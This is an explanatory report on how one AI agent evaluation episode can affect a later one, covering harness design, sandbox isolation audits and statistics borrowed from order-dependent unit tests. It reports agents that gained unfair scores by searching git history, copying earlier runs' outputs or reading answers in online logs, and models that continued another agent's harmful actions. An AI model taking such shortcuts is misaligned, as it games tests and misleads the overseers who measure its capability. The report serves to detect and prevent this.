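# Detecting when one AI agent evaluation episode affects the result of a later one

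## Evaluation episodes and the state they leave behind

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse websites or send messages as well as reply with text. Developers and outside evaluators measure an agent by giving it many tasks and counting how many it completes. The agent changes its environment as it works, and some of those changes can remain after the attempt ends. They can then affect the result of a later attempt, which is called state leakage when nobody intended it. State leakage can make an agent look more or less capable than it is, and evaluators can't detect it from the final score alone.

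Few studies have looked directly for state leakage between agent attempts. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from software testing, where programmers had the same problem with small automated tests years earlier.

### How an evaluation runs

A task is one problem with defined inputs and a rule for success, such as fixing a particular bug or booking a particular flight. An episode is one agent's attempt at a task, from the starting state to the grade. Language models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often repeat a task several times. These repeated attempts are also called trials.

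The harness is the software that starts each episode, gives the agent its tools, records what happens and passes the result to a grader. The grader is the code, or sometimes a second model or a person, that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The agent works inside a sandbox. This is usually a container, a sealed-off bundle of files and programs that behaves much like a small separate computer, but it can also be a virtual machine or a simulated service.

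Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) describes how the benchmark's usual harness, Harbor, starts a fresh container for each task, puts the agent inside and records its actions. When the agent stops, a verifier inspects the container and grades the attempt. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports scores on this benchmark averaged over four separate attempts at each task.

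The verifier grades the state of the container, and most agent evaluations work this way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the evaluation checks whether a reservation exists in the database. A good agent evaluation therefore needs real changes to a real database, and those changes can affect a later episode.

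Score calculations assume that earlier trials don't affect later ones. Suppose an agent solves a task 75% of the time. If three trials are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. In an extreme case, a successful first trial leaves its solution where the later trials always find it and copy it. The chance that all three succeed is then 75%, the same as the chance that the first one does. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) makes the general point that an evaluator can still compute the formula when one trial changes the next, but the result is no longer the probability that independent trials all succeed.

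### What one coding episode can leave

In an invented example, an agent is asked to fix a login bug in an online shop's code. It opens the repository, which holds the project's files and their history in git, a program that stores snapshots of code. Each snapshot is a commit, and a branch is a named line of commits. The agent makes a branch, edits four files, and commits a poor fix and then a better one. It installs a missing library. It starts the shop's server in the background, signs in as a test customer and places an order to check that it stays logged in. It also writes logs to a temporary folder and saves a note about the bug's cause to a memory store that its software keeps between sessions. Finally, it opens a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) on a code-hosting site. The grader runs its tests and the episode ends. Anything the agent created, installed or started may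 still be there afterward.

| What remains | What it could do to a later episode |
|---|---|
| Edited files | The next agent starts from code with the bug already repaired, or half repaired |
| Git commits and branches | A search of the history turns up a worked solution, even after someone restores the files |
| Temporary files | Old scripts and logs give away partial answers, or fill the disk |
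| Installed packages and package caches | Setup goes faster, or the wrong version of a library breaks the build |
| Background processes | The old server still occupies memory and a network port |
| Database rows | A search or a count returns a different answer |
| Login sessions | The next agent starts out signed in, perhaps as the wrong customer |
| Notes in a memory store | Advice from the earlier episode, right or wrong, enters the next agent's instructions |
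| Pages on outside services | The pull request stays online after the harness destroys the sandbox |

Each of these is shared state as soon as another episode can read it or be affected by it. How much survives depends on what gets cleaned between episodes. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, ran agents on 60 bioinformatics problems in rented cloud containers. When the cloud provider reused a container, the setup cleared only the working folder, so installed packages, the temporary folder and the administrator's home folder all persisted. Agents successfully installed packages in 90 runs. Kassis found no sign that any agent had read another run's results, but the logs did not record which container served which run, so nobody can now determine which runs inherited state from earlier ones.

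Episodes that each get a new folder may still share a machine. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes such a setup as content isolation, not a security sandbox. An agent's commands could in principle reach outside the folder, so the researchers keep the full record of tool use to check whether any did.

Cleaning is also complicated by operations that the agent requested but that may finish after the harness stops asking it for actions. If the harness restores a database while an old write is still queued, that write can later change the restored database. Casheekar and Tangirala include queues and callbacks among the things to check, along with the more obvious processes, credentials and external accounts.

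### Three routes from one episode to another

The most direct influence on a trial comes from earlier trials of the same task. They leave behind attempts at the same problem the next agent faces, which can raise its score sharply. Anthropic, for instance, saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history from previous trials. Earlier trials can also lower a score. If the task is to register a customer under a certain name, and an earlier trial has already taken the name, a correct attempt may produce an error.

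An earlier episode of a different task can also leave state behind. The standard example is WebArena, a benchmark of browsing tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) explains that one container per website serves all the tasks, so when an agent submits a pull request in GitLab, every later task runs on a site that contains it. The official advice is to reset after a pass through the whole benchmark. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to fixed links between task settings and particular containers, and warns of "potential state leakage across tasks". Both papers identify a way one task could affect a later one, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in scores.

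A reset can block one of these routes and leave the other open. In *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), agents work through a stream of web tasks three times, and the experimenters restore the websites between rounds, so an agent in round two does not encounter changes left by its round-one attempt at the same task. Within a round, however, they do not reset the sites between tasks. For the phone tasks in the same paper, the benchmark restores the device before every task, which blocks both routes.

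The remaining route is between episodes that overlap in time. Harnesses run many episodes in parallel because running them one after another takes too long. Two agents can then overwrite the same file, compete for the same memory or lock each other out of an account. Each episode can affect the other, and the effects can change with small differences in timing, so start times are not enough to determine which episode affected which. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark for agents that save files about their users, therefore forbids parallel workers from sharing any writable profile, memory, skill, cache or log. Each worker also discards or restores its sandbox before it takes the next task.

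Some evaluations share state on purpose. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* puts two agents in one container as a team and counts their work as a single trial. Other systems keep notes or skills that the agent accumulates from task to task, so the tasks have to run in sequence, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out. Carry-over means any effect of an earlier episode on a later one, intended or not. It is leakage when the evaluator meant the episodes to be separate.

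### Order dependence in unit tests

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks one small part of a program. Programmers run hundreds of them in a row and expect the same results in any order. A test is order-dependent if its result depends on which tests ran before it.

Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, give an example of two tests from a real project. The first test puts the word "hi" on a web page, and the second checks that the page contains "hi" without adding it itself. Both pass in the written order, but the second fails if it runs alone or before the first.

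Software researchers call the second test brittle because it fails alone and passes only after another test, called the state-setter, has set up the state it needs. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) credits the researchers Huo and Clause with identifying brittle tests.

State left behind by one test can also make a later test fail. Suppose the example has another test, which checks that the page is empty. This test passes alone but fails after the test that writes "hi". The failing test is called a victim, and the test that wrote on the page is its polluter. The same test can be a polluter for one test and a state-setter for another. If another test wipes the page between the polluter and the victim, the victim passes again, and the test that wiped the page is called a cleaner. *A Generic Approach to Fix Test Flakiness in Real-World Projects* (2024) adds the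 term state-unsetter for a test that removes the state a brittle test needs, causing the brittle test to fail.

These names fit agents fairly well. An episode that deletes a customer's record pollutes a later task that asks for the customer's address, and so does one that fills the disk. An episode that leaves a working solution in view is a state-setter for any agent that could not have solved the task alone. A milder state-setter only saves the later agent time. In the runs by Kassis, each attempt had 35 minutes, and agents with the plain prompt ran out of time in 17 of 180 attempts. An already installed package could have let a slow attempt finish in time, though there is no evidence that this happened. An agent that restarts a hung server for its own purposes is a cleaner for the next agent.

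Casheekar and Tangirala deliberately built a polluter (run A) and a victim (run B). They replayed fixed tool calls, without a language model, against a small service on their own machine. Run A requests a write, which the service applies after a set delay. Run B then stores its own starting value in the service and passes if that value is still there at scoring. When the runs shared the service, A's write made B fail in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs with a delay above zero. In the other 50, the service applied the write immediately and B's setup overwrote it. When B ran before A, none of the 200 pairs failed. The experiment shows that the order of two runs can change a grade even when every action stays the same. It doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the experimenters imposed both the delay and the sharing.

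A later episode has a data dependency on an earlier one when it reads something the earlier one wrote, whether or not its result changes. For example, an agent may list an old folder and ignore the contents. Rerun noise is the variation between repeated episodes with the same task and starting state. Software testers make a similar distinction. They call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code, but *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) uses "order-dependent" only for flaky tests whose result changes with the test order, which excludes flakiness from causes such as timing. Agents have far more rerun noise than most unit tests, so a pass in one episode and a failure in the next is weak evidence that state leaked between them.

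### Answers that were there from the start

An agent can also find a solution that no earlier episode left behind. SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real repairs to public software and gives the agent the repository as it stood before the repair. Unless someone prunes the git history, it still contains the later commit that made the repair. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe a training run at their company, Poolside, whose score on this benchmark rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The agent had been searching the history for the reference solution.

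CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a plainer case in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string. The agents found a solution string that had been left in a configuration file.

These answers inflate scores, but they are not state leakage between episodes, because they appear even in a fresh run, meaning an episode that starts from a verified copy of the intended initial state with nothing left by other episodes. A future commit, for example, is present in every fresh run. Shuffling the tasks will not expose it, because it is present whatever the order, and a perfect reset will restore it each time.

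A search of Git history can list a developer's future repair next to a commit from yesterday's trial, so the two are easy to confuse. An evaluator can separate them by checking whether the commit exists in the original task image, the stored copy from which the harness creates each container. This check fails if someone made the image from a used container, because every episode then starts with the earlier trial's leftovers, regardless of the order in which the episodes run. The stored copy therefore has to match the state the task's designer intended, and matching the last saved image is not enough.

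The same reasoning applies outside the sandbox. CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, solving Cybench challenges with the help of walkthroughs on the public web. Competitors and organisers of the original contests had published those walkthroughs, so they were available regardless of which episodes had run earlier. If an agent had posted one during an earlier episode, using it in a later episode would have been leakage.

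## Reported cases and audits of shared evaluation environments

The clearest published case of one trial helping another is in Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evaluations. On some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the git history from previous trials. Anthropic gives this as an example of shared state inflating performance, but doesn't report the number of tasks or trials, the size of the advantage, or how its staff noticed. They regularly read transcripts, the complete records of an agent's output, tool calls and tool results, so someone may have seen the agent searching old commits.

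The same passage warns that shared state can also lower scores. Leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several trials fail together, though the guide describes no specific case. Trials failing together is weak evidence of leakage, because every trial may also fail on a machine with too little memory for the task, and a fresh run there would fail too.

*ResearchGym* (2026) describes a case from its benchmark, in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning research. An agent running in Claude Code, a program for coding with Claude, found five directories from earlier runs and copied files that those runs had computed. The researchers noticed this during early integration work and fixed it before the final runs, so it shouldn't affect the published scores. They don't report how much the copying changed that run's score. The effect could have been large, because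 the tasks involve training models on a single graphics processor with a limit of 12 or 24 hours, and a finished file might save an agent much of that time.

A third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Casheekar and Tangirala, one agent in a cyber test left behind instructions and artifacts, which agents in later episodes found and used. Written instructions are easier for an agent to use than an old commit, whose purpose it has to work out. Their summary doesn't include the number of episodes involved or any scores, and they caution that such reports don't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

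### Earlier agents' work on the public web

Agents that search the web to answer difficult questions can find records of other agents answering the same questions. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from an audit of how search agents come across benchmark answers online.

In one trajectory, the agent suspected that a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, contained its question. It opened the page and found an earlier system's evaluation logs, including that system's final answer and information about whether it was correct. In another trajectory, the agent opened a file on GitHub that recorded a different model's search. It read the file as a web page and then in raw form, and both versions contained the answer to its question. Such a record can help an agent more than an answer key, since it may also contain the earlier agent's search queries,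 evidence and reasoning.

These traces came from other evaluations and were already public when the later agent started, so neither a reset nor a new task order would remove them. They fit what NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, calls solution contamination, in which an agent uses information that would not be available in the realistic setting the evaluation is meant to imitate. Because the information came from an earlier agent's attempt, the traces can still carry the effects of one episode into a later one, but an evaluator has to block access to them at the web connection.

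Pang and colleagues looked for leaks in two steps. They first used pattern matching to flag searches and page requests aimed at benchmark-related sites, then used a language model to check whether the returned content closely matched the original question. They counted a trajectory as leaked only when both steps flagged it, and found leak rates between 2.1% and 11.2% for the five models they checked.

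Access to leaked answers evidently raised accuracy far more for Agents-A1 than for Apodex-mini. After web pages were filtered and file access was restricted, Agents-A1's accuracy on the leaked trajectories fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. Those trajectories were 11.2% of the total, so this accounts for a fall of about 5 points in overall accuracy, which matches the measured drop from 63.4% to 58.3%. Apodex-mini's accuracy on the leaked trajectories fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%, and its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

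None of this measures the effect of earlier agents' traces. The figures also cover answer keys in datasets, answers printed in research papers and corrections posted by users, and Pang and colleagues don't report the traces separately. They are also cautious about drawing conclusions from a single trajectory. One agent read an annotated answer after finding the same answer in independent sources. Another read a correction to a benchmark answer, repeated it in its reasoning, and was still marked wrong.

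### The Tencent audit

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately exchanged messages. The episode led researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab to examine whether public evaluation software allows similar contact (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*). They did not try to reconstruct OpenAI's private systems.

One audit covers 14 deployment cases across 15 public code repositories, for agents that write code, use a terminal, operate browsers, desktops and phones, or call business software. The auditors read the official default settings, the configurations developers had published for large batches of runs, and launch instructions from other groups that use the same benchmarks. They archived 70 source and documentation files at fixed commits.

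Reading code can identify something two episodes share, but it can't confirm that information passes from one to the other, so the researchers also ran five local probes, which are small experiments on particular channels and barriers. The table lists the cases they considered most relevant and the kind of evidence for each.

| Deployment | What separates or connects episodes | What the researchers found | Evidence |
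|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent on Docker | Separate containers on one default network | Three fresh markers passed between containers | Probe |
| Harbor on Docker | A separate network for each project | A request to the other container timed out | Probe |
| SWE-Bench Pro scoring | Separate result names, but one workspace per task and output folder | One attempt could overwrite another's files | Probe |
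| WebArena run through BrowserGym and AgentLab | Shared websites and accounts | A candidate channel, with scheduling that limits interference | Source code |
| Inspect's generated Docker templates | Networking switched off in the sandbox | The template specifies no network | Source code |
| τ-bench retail tasks | Fresh data for each trial | Two loads produced independent copies | Probe |

mini-SWE-agent is a small coding agent that comes with its own software for running commands in containers. It uses Docker, a widely used container program, and doesn't give each trial its own network, so Docker attaches all the containers to a default one. The researchers started two containers with the unmodified code. In the first they placed a marker, a newly generated piece of text that the second container had no other way of knowing, and made it available through a small service. The second container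 then read it. They did this with three markers, and all three arrived exactly as sent.

The first container sent the marker to the second over the default network, without a shared folder. The second container had no local copy of the file, and an attempt to read the marker failed before the first container had sent it. When the researchers switched off networking in the second container, the read failed but ordinary commands still worked.

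Wu and colleagues showed only that information can pass between containers. They gave the second container the address of the first, and no language model took part, so they didn't test whether an agent would look for a neighbouring container or use what it found there. The path also works only while both containers are running, so it applies to parallel episodes, not to one that starts after the first container has gone.

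The Harbor harness also uses Docker but gave the opposite result. Its standard template creates a separate network for each project. The sending container could read its own marker, which showed that the service was working, but the receiving container's request timed out. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the use of containers alone whether two episodes can communicate. That also depends on the network settings, which a developer may not have chosen deliberately.

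The audit found a different problem in the scoring code for SWE-Bench Pro. Two attempts at the same task use the same workspace if they share an output folder, even if the evaluator gives them different labels and the code therefore saves their results under different file names. By calling the scoring functions directly, the researchers reproduced a case in which one attempt overwrote another's files. Such an overwrite could raise or lower a score, but the probe doesn't show that any published score was wrong. Because the overwrite happens during scoring, it also isn't evidence of what the agents did.

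The evidence for WebArena comes only from source code. BrowserGym, a package for running browser agents, connects episodes to fixed URLs and uses shared account settings. Each episode can have its own browser context, but that doesn't give it its own copy of the website's database. If one agent changes an account's saved address, another agent signed in to the same account could see the new address.

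AgentLab schedules episodes according to the dependencies between tasks, and the WebArena setup doesn't run different random seeds in parallel. These precautions reduce interference, but an object that one episode leaves on the website could still affect a later episode, even if the two never overlap. Wu and colleagues call this a candidate channel, but they did not run a probe to test it.

Some deployments had no open channel between episodes. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, generates Docker templates with networking turned off. The retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, load a new copy of the shop's data for each trial, and in the probe two loaded copies were independent.

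The researchers chose the deployments on purpose and tested only selected mechanisms, so the table shouldn't be turned into a failure rate. The results also depend on where an evaluation runs. Published instructions for running SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench use the cloud services Modal and Daytona, but the audit didn't test how cloud sandboxes behave. Two laboratories can thus report scores on the same benchmark with quite different barriers between episodes. Wu and colleagues want evaluators to report the harness version, the container service, the network boundaries and any writable shared state, and to send test markers between successive runs as well as simultaneous ones.

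### What evaluators disclose

Casheekar and Tangirala examined the papers and documentation for ten public evaluation protocols, including WebArena, SWE-bench, τ-bench and Cybench. Readers of a benchmark score usually have only these sources to go by. Casheekar and Tangirala looked for evidence that each run's result was final and that runs could count as separate trials. The sources explicitly described a reset, or a deliberate decision to keep state, more often than they described unfinished operations or gave evidence for scoring runs separately.

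The review counts only documented safeguards. A harness may isolate its runs without documenting it, so gaps in the documentation don't show that leakage occurred, but they do prevent readers from ruling it out. A statement that the environment "was reset" doesn't specify what the reset restored.

The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes an item on clearing all legacy data and state before each new task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), which audits a task collection called AutoLab, lists preventing the reuse of state across trials among the most valuable repairs. The audit found 24 AutoLab tasks open to shortcuts, and 19 of them had problems with hidden state or the evaluation pipeline. Those categories are much broader than leakage between trials, so the count is a poor guide to how common leakage is.

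### From an open path to a changed score

Leakage can change a score through something an agent reads only if the agent can access the leaked information, reads it, and gets a different result because of it. Most of the published evidence shows only the first condition or the first two.

In the bioinformatics runs by Kassis, the jobs reused containers and mounted shared cloud volumes that held the problem archives and the outputs of other runs. The command logs contain two cases in which an agent listed the contents of a directory, but none in which an agent read another run's results.

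*PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software testing, reports a case in which agents read files they shouldn't have seen. The harness used a program called patch to alter code before each task, and it sometimes left backup copies behind. The copies came from the harness, not an earlier episode, so this isn't state leakage, but the statistics are still relevant. The researchers searched the agents' records for five kinds of command that read the backups and found matches in 383 of 4,800 workspaces (8.0%).

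They then compared runs on the same problems, across 160 groups of runs, and found no detectable effect on recall, the score they were testing. The p-value was 0.31, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one they saw. This result can't rule out a small effect, or a large one on a few problems, but it does show that counting the agents that read a leaked file is a bad substitute for measuring the damage. The researchers fixed the harness anyway and reran all three runs in every affected group, 672 workspaces in total.

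Several agents in the AutoLab audit completed tasks legitimately even though a shortcut was available. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* argues that an evaluation can't depend on agents ignoring a shortcut, since the next one may take it. It therefore seems right to repair a harness that leaves a shortcut open, but not to lower an old score by a guessed amount.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues found evidence that inherited work can strongly influence agents. They gave four models 20 scenarios each. On ordinary tasks, the models carried out a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When the researchers inserted another model's unfinished harmful work into the conversation history and told the agent to continue, the rate was between 40% and 95%. The inserted history included a harmful tool call that was ready to run. A note found in a folder may influence an agent much less,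 and the researchers acknowledge that messages between agents may differ in authority, format and content. The experiment also measured prohibited actions rather than changes in task scores.

A more direct way to measure an effect is to close one channel and keep everything else the same. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for SWE-Bench Pro. One group of agents gets the public containers, and the other gets the same working files with the developers' later commits removed. If agents had been using those commits, the success rate should fall in the second group by more than the ordinary variation between runs. The comparison tests the effect of commits that were present from the start, but it would work equally well for commits left by earlier trials. Anthropic's guide includes no such comparison for its own case.

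*SWE-Residual* (2026) deliberately starts one agent from the state another agent left after working on a coding or terminal task for up to eight hours. The collection has 198 of these states from 111 tasks, and the terminal states include processes that were still running. Researchers can use it to study how an agent handles an earlier agent's work, but not to estimate how often ordinary episodes leave something harmful or helpful behind, because the construction process drops runs that made no lasting changes and two reviewers assess the remaining candidates.

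### What transcripts miss

In the git case, the ResearchGym case and the UK cyber test, an agent found something from an earlier run and used it. Such actions leave commands in a transcript that a reader can recognise, which is probably part of why these cases dominate the published record.

Reading transcripts can also show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution, and it catches problems that nobody thought to write a check for. Anthropic notes that the work takes a long time, reviewers get tired, and coverage is inconsistent. The method also tends to produce impressions rather than the numbers an evaluator needs.

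Automatic searches can cover thousands of transcripts, but they find only what their designers anticipated. The PBT-Bench patterns matched commands aimed at backup files with a particular ending, so an agent that ran a script to open every file in a folder might have read the same backups undetected. The two-step method in *Glasseek* requires both steps to agree, which removes false alarms but can also discard real leaks.

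Harmful leakage is even harder to see. If an earlier episode deleted the record of a customer whose address a later task requires, the transcript contains a sensible search and an empty result. The transcript would look the same if the agent had searched in the wrong place, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the database should have contained will probably blame the agent. A slow machine or a full disk causes similar confusion. The small number of published cases in which one agent episode harmed a later one is therefore weak evidence that such episodes are rare.

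A transcript can show that an agent opened an old file, but evaluators may not be able to tell which episode wrote that file unless the harness also recorded where and when each episode ran.

The published cases also don't show how often leaks between episodes occur. Anthropic refers only to "some" evaluations and "some" tasks, and the ResearchGym case involves a single agent during development. A count of published cases would mostly reflect who looked for leaks and who chose to report them, since an evaluator who finds a leak early may fix it without mentioning it. Even an evaluator who read every transcript carefully would miss some leaks, such as the overwrite in SWE-Bench Pro, which happens in the scoring code and isn't recorded in the agent's transcript.

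## What order dependence means, and how agent episodes differ from unit tests

An evaluator who wants to measure state leakage, and not only collect reports of it, needs a definition that an experiment can check. Let t be a task, and let h be a history, meaning everything that other episodes have done by the time an attempt at t starts. Attempts at t are independent of earlier episodes if

P(success on t given h) = P(success on t in a fresh run)

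for every history h that the harness allows. If the two probabilities differ for at least one of those histories, the task is order-dependent.

For a deterministic test, both probabilities are either 0 or 1, so the equation holds only if the test gives the same result after every history as in a fresh run. A single different result therefore proves dependence for such a test, but not for an agent, whose results can vary between identical runs.

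The history has to include both which tasks came earlier and what the agent did in them. Agents act differently from run to run, so one task order can produce many histories, and their effects can cancel. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time in a fresh run. An earlier episode is equally likely to leave a useful script, which raises the rate to 70%, or a broken library, which lowers it to 30%. The average success rate over many runs in this order is still 50%, even though both histories violate the equation.

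The left side of the equation means the success rate when someone deliberately runs t after h and keeps other conditions the same. Observing which histories happen to precede a success isn't enough to measure it. If a model provider's servers slow down every afternoon, for example, episodes that follow a failure will fail more often than others, although no episode affected another.

Software testers have often used a different baseline. *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) takes the results of a test suite's default order as the expected ones, and calls a test dependent if its result differs when some or all of the suite's tests run in another order. This suits developers because they normally see the default order, but the default result can be misleading. In Apache CLI, a library for reading command-line options, two tests failed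 when run alone because the library had a real fault. In the default order, earlier tests had already set the missing value, so both passed, and the fault survived for three years after the first bug report. An agent's score should describe work from the intended starting state, so the fresh run is a better baseline for agents.

Zhang and colleagues collected 96 dependent tests from public bug trackers, and one of them depended on itself. Running it twice gave a different result from running it once, because it changed a database that it also read. Self-dependence matters little in a test suite, where each test normally runs once, but it matters for agents because evaluators run the same task repeatedly.

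### Writing, reading and a changed result

An earlier episode affects a later one in three steps. First, the earlier episode adds, changes, deletes, or uses up something in shared state. Next, the later episode reads what changed or runs into a limit that the change created. Finally, the later episode's result, or its chance of success, differs from what it would have been in a fresh run.

Each step can happen without the next. An agent may leave a log in a temporary folder that no later agent opens. The next episode's setup may also overwrite a value before anything reads it, as happened in some of Casheekar and Tangirala's runs.

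Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction by treating agents as points in a network. Their audit looks for possible connections between episodes. They count a connection as a contact only when the receiving agent imports what the other agent produced, and they treat the chance that it then acts on this material separately.

An agent can also take in material without acting on it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which examines attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory, discusses cases where the agent stores a planted rule but doesn't follow it. In the PBT-Bench runs, agents read leftover backup files with no detectable effect on their scores.

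A result can change even when the later episode reads nothing the earlier one left. *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) describes a Java test that starts a server and has to finish within 1.5 seconds. Earlier tests can trigger Java's just-in-time compiler, which translates heavily used code into faster instructions, and the server then starts sooner. The test failed in 39.1% of runs on its own but only 10.9% of runs within its suite, where the failure rate ranged from 0% to 20.1% depending on the order. Similarly, a package cache filled by an earlier episode could help a later agent finish within its time limit. A detector that records only which files an agent opens would miss effects caused only by changes in speed.

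The chain also helps explain why large leaks can have small average effects. In an invented example, an earlier episode leaves a working solution 40% of the time, the later agent opens it in 25% of those cases, and opening it raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. If agents that open the solution would otherwise have done as well as those that don't, average success rises by 0.4 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

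Detecting a 4-point difference from scores alone takes about 2,450 runs with the earlier episode and another 2,450 without it, using the usual sample-size formula with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the later agent opens the leftover solution in 10% of runs, so 30 complete logs have a 96% chance of containing at least one case. The evaluator could then measure how much the solution affects the score by giving it to some agents and not to others. Detecting a rise from 50% to 90% takes only about 20 runs in each group.

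### Noninterference

Computer security has a requirement, called noninterference, with nearly the same form as the equation for independence. In the version relevant here, an untrusted input must not influence an output that people rely on. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) apply this requirement to tests of whether attacks on agents succeed. Their untrusted inputs are details that should not affect the grade, such as the order in which the harness lists the agent's tools. A system satisfies their "decision noninterference" if the grade on each case has the same probability distribution whatever values these details take.

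Bounite and Iklassov didn't study leftovers from earlier episodes, and a leftover solution isn't an irrelevant detail to the agent that finds it. But replacing the tool orders in their requirement with histories, including the empty history of a fresh run, gives the equation above.

Their reasoning about evidence also applies to agent episodes. No single run can show a violation, because one pass or failure doesn't show what would have happened under another history. In a deterministic system, two runs that differ only in their history show a violation if their grades differ. In a system with random outcomes, even identical runs can get different grades, so the evaluator has to repeat the task under each history and compare the success rates.

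As a shortcut, the evaluator can measure how often two runs with different histories receive different grades and compare this with the rate for two runs with the same history, which Bounite and Iklassov call the floor. A real excess over the floor shows that the history matters, but finding no excess doesn't rule out an effect.

In their example, a case succeeds with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.6 in another. Two runs in the first state disagree half the time, and a run from each state also disagree half the time, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The disagreement rate would still be one half if the second probability were 0.9, so the evaluator would see no excess over the first state's floor even though the success rates are far apart.

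Total scores have a similar weakness because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in many of Bounite and Iklassov's runs. They also point out that an evaluator may choose the state instead of drawing it at random. An evaluator who tries several task orders and reports the most favourable one can get a larger effect than the average over random orders would suggest. Testing ten histories also can't rule out an effect from an eleventh, so Bounite and Iklassov prefer to remove an influence by design where possible.

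### Five trials in one repository

Suppose an evaluator runs five trials of a coding task in one repository without cleaning it between trials. In a fresh run, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5. Once any trial succeeds, its solution remains in the git history, and every later trial succeeds with probability 0.9. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic has reported earlier trials affecting later ones through git history.

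Before trial k, the chance that no trial has yet succeeded is 0.5^(k−1). The chance that trial k succeeds is therefore 0.5 × 0.5^(k−1) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5^(k−1)).

| Trial | Chance that no earlier trial succeeded | Chance that this trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 85% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 87.5% |

The expected average score is 74.5%, compared with 50% for five fresh runs. Evaluators also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. The leak affects these two measures very differently.

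| Measure | Five fresh runs | Five trials with the leak | Formula for independent trials, using the leaked average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| At least one success (pass@5) | 96.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 3.1% | 32.8% | 22.9% |

The leak doesn't change the true chance of at least one success, because it begins only after the first success. The chance that all five succeed rises more than tenfold, from 0.5⁵ to 0.5 × 0.9⁴. An evaluator who puts the inflated 74.5% into the usual formulas overestimates the chance of at least one success and underestimates the chance that all five succeed.

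The leak also makes the score less certain than it appears. The standard deviation of the five-trial average is 25.6 percentage points, while the formula for independent trials gives 19.5. The score tends to be higher the earlier the first success occurs, so five trials provide less information than five independent runs would.

A rise in the average success rate from the first trial to the fifth is better evidence of this leak than successes that follow successes, which are common even without a leak when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Without leakage, a trial that follows a success on the same task succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 50% overall, because the first success was probably on an easy task. The average across all tasks is still 50% for both second and fifth trials. If the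 average does rise, the evaluator still has to rule out other changes over time, such as a faster server.

### Random results

Studies of order-dependent unit tests often exclude random results from the start. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* requires an order-dependent test to give the same result whenever the order is the same. Hashemi and colleagues ran each new order ten times and counted a failing test as order-dependent only if it failed every time.

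Such a rule would rarely detect even a very harmful leak between agent episodes. If leftovers reduce an agent's success rate from 90% to 30%, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

Lam and colleagues classify tests in a way that suits agents better. They compare a test's failure rates when the tests are run in different orders, and check statistically whether any rate differs from the others.

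| Category used by Lam and colleagues | Failure rates in different orders | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not flaky | 0% in every order, or 100% in every order | A task the agent always solves, or never solves |
| Order-dependent | 0% in some orders and 100% in the others | An easy task that becomes impossible after another episode deletes a record |
| Non-deterministic, order-dependent | At least one rate between 0% and 100%, and a significant difference between orders | A leaked solution that raises success from 50% to 90% |
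| Non-deterministic, order-independent | At least one rate between 0% and 100%, and no significant difference | Ordinary rerun noise |

Lam and colleagues found that most of the tests they examined with the label "non-order-dependent" did depend on order. Earlier researchers had used that label for both kinds of non-deterministic test.

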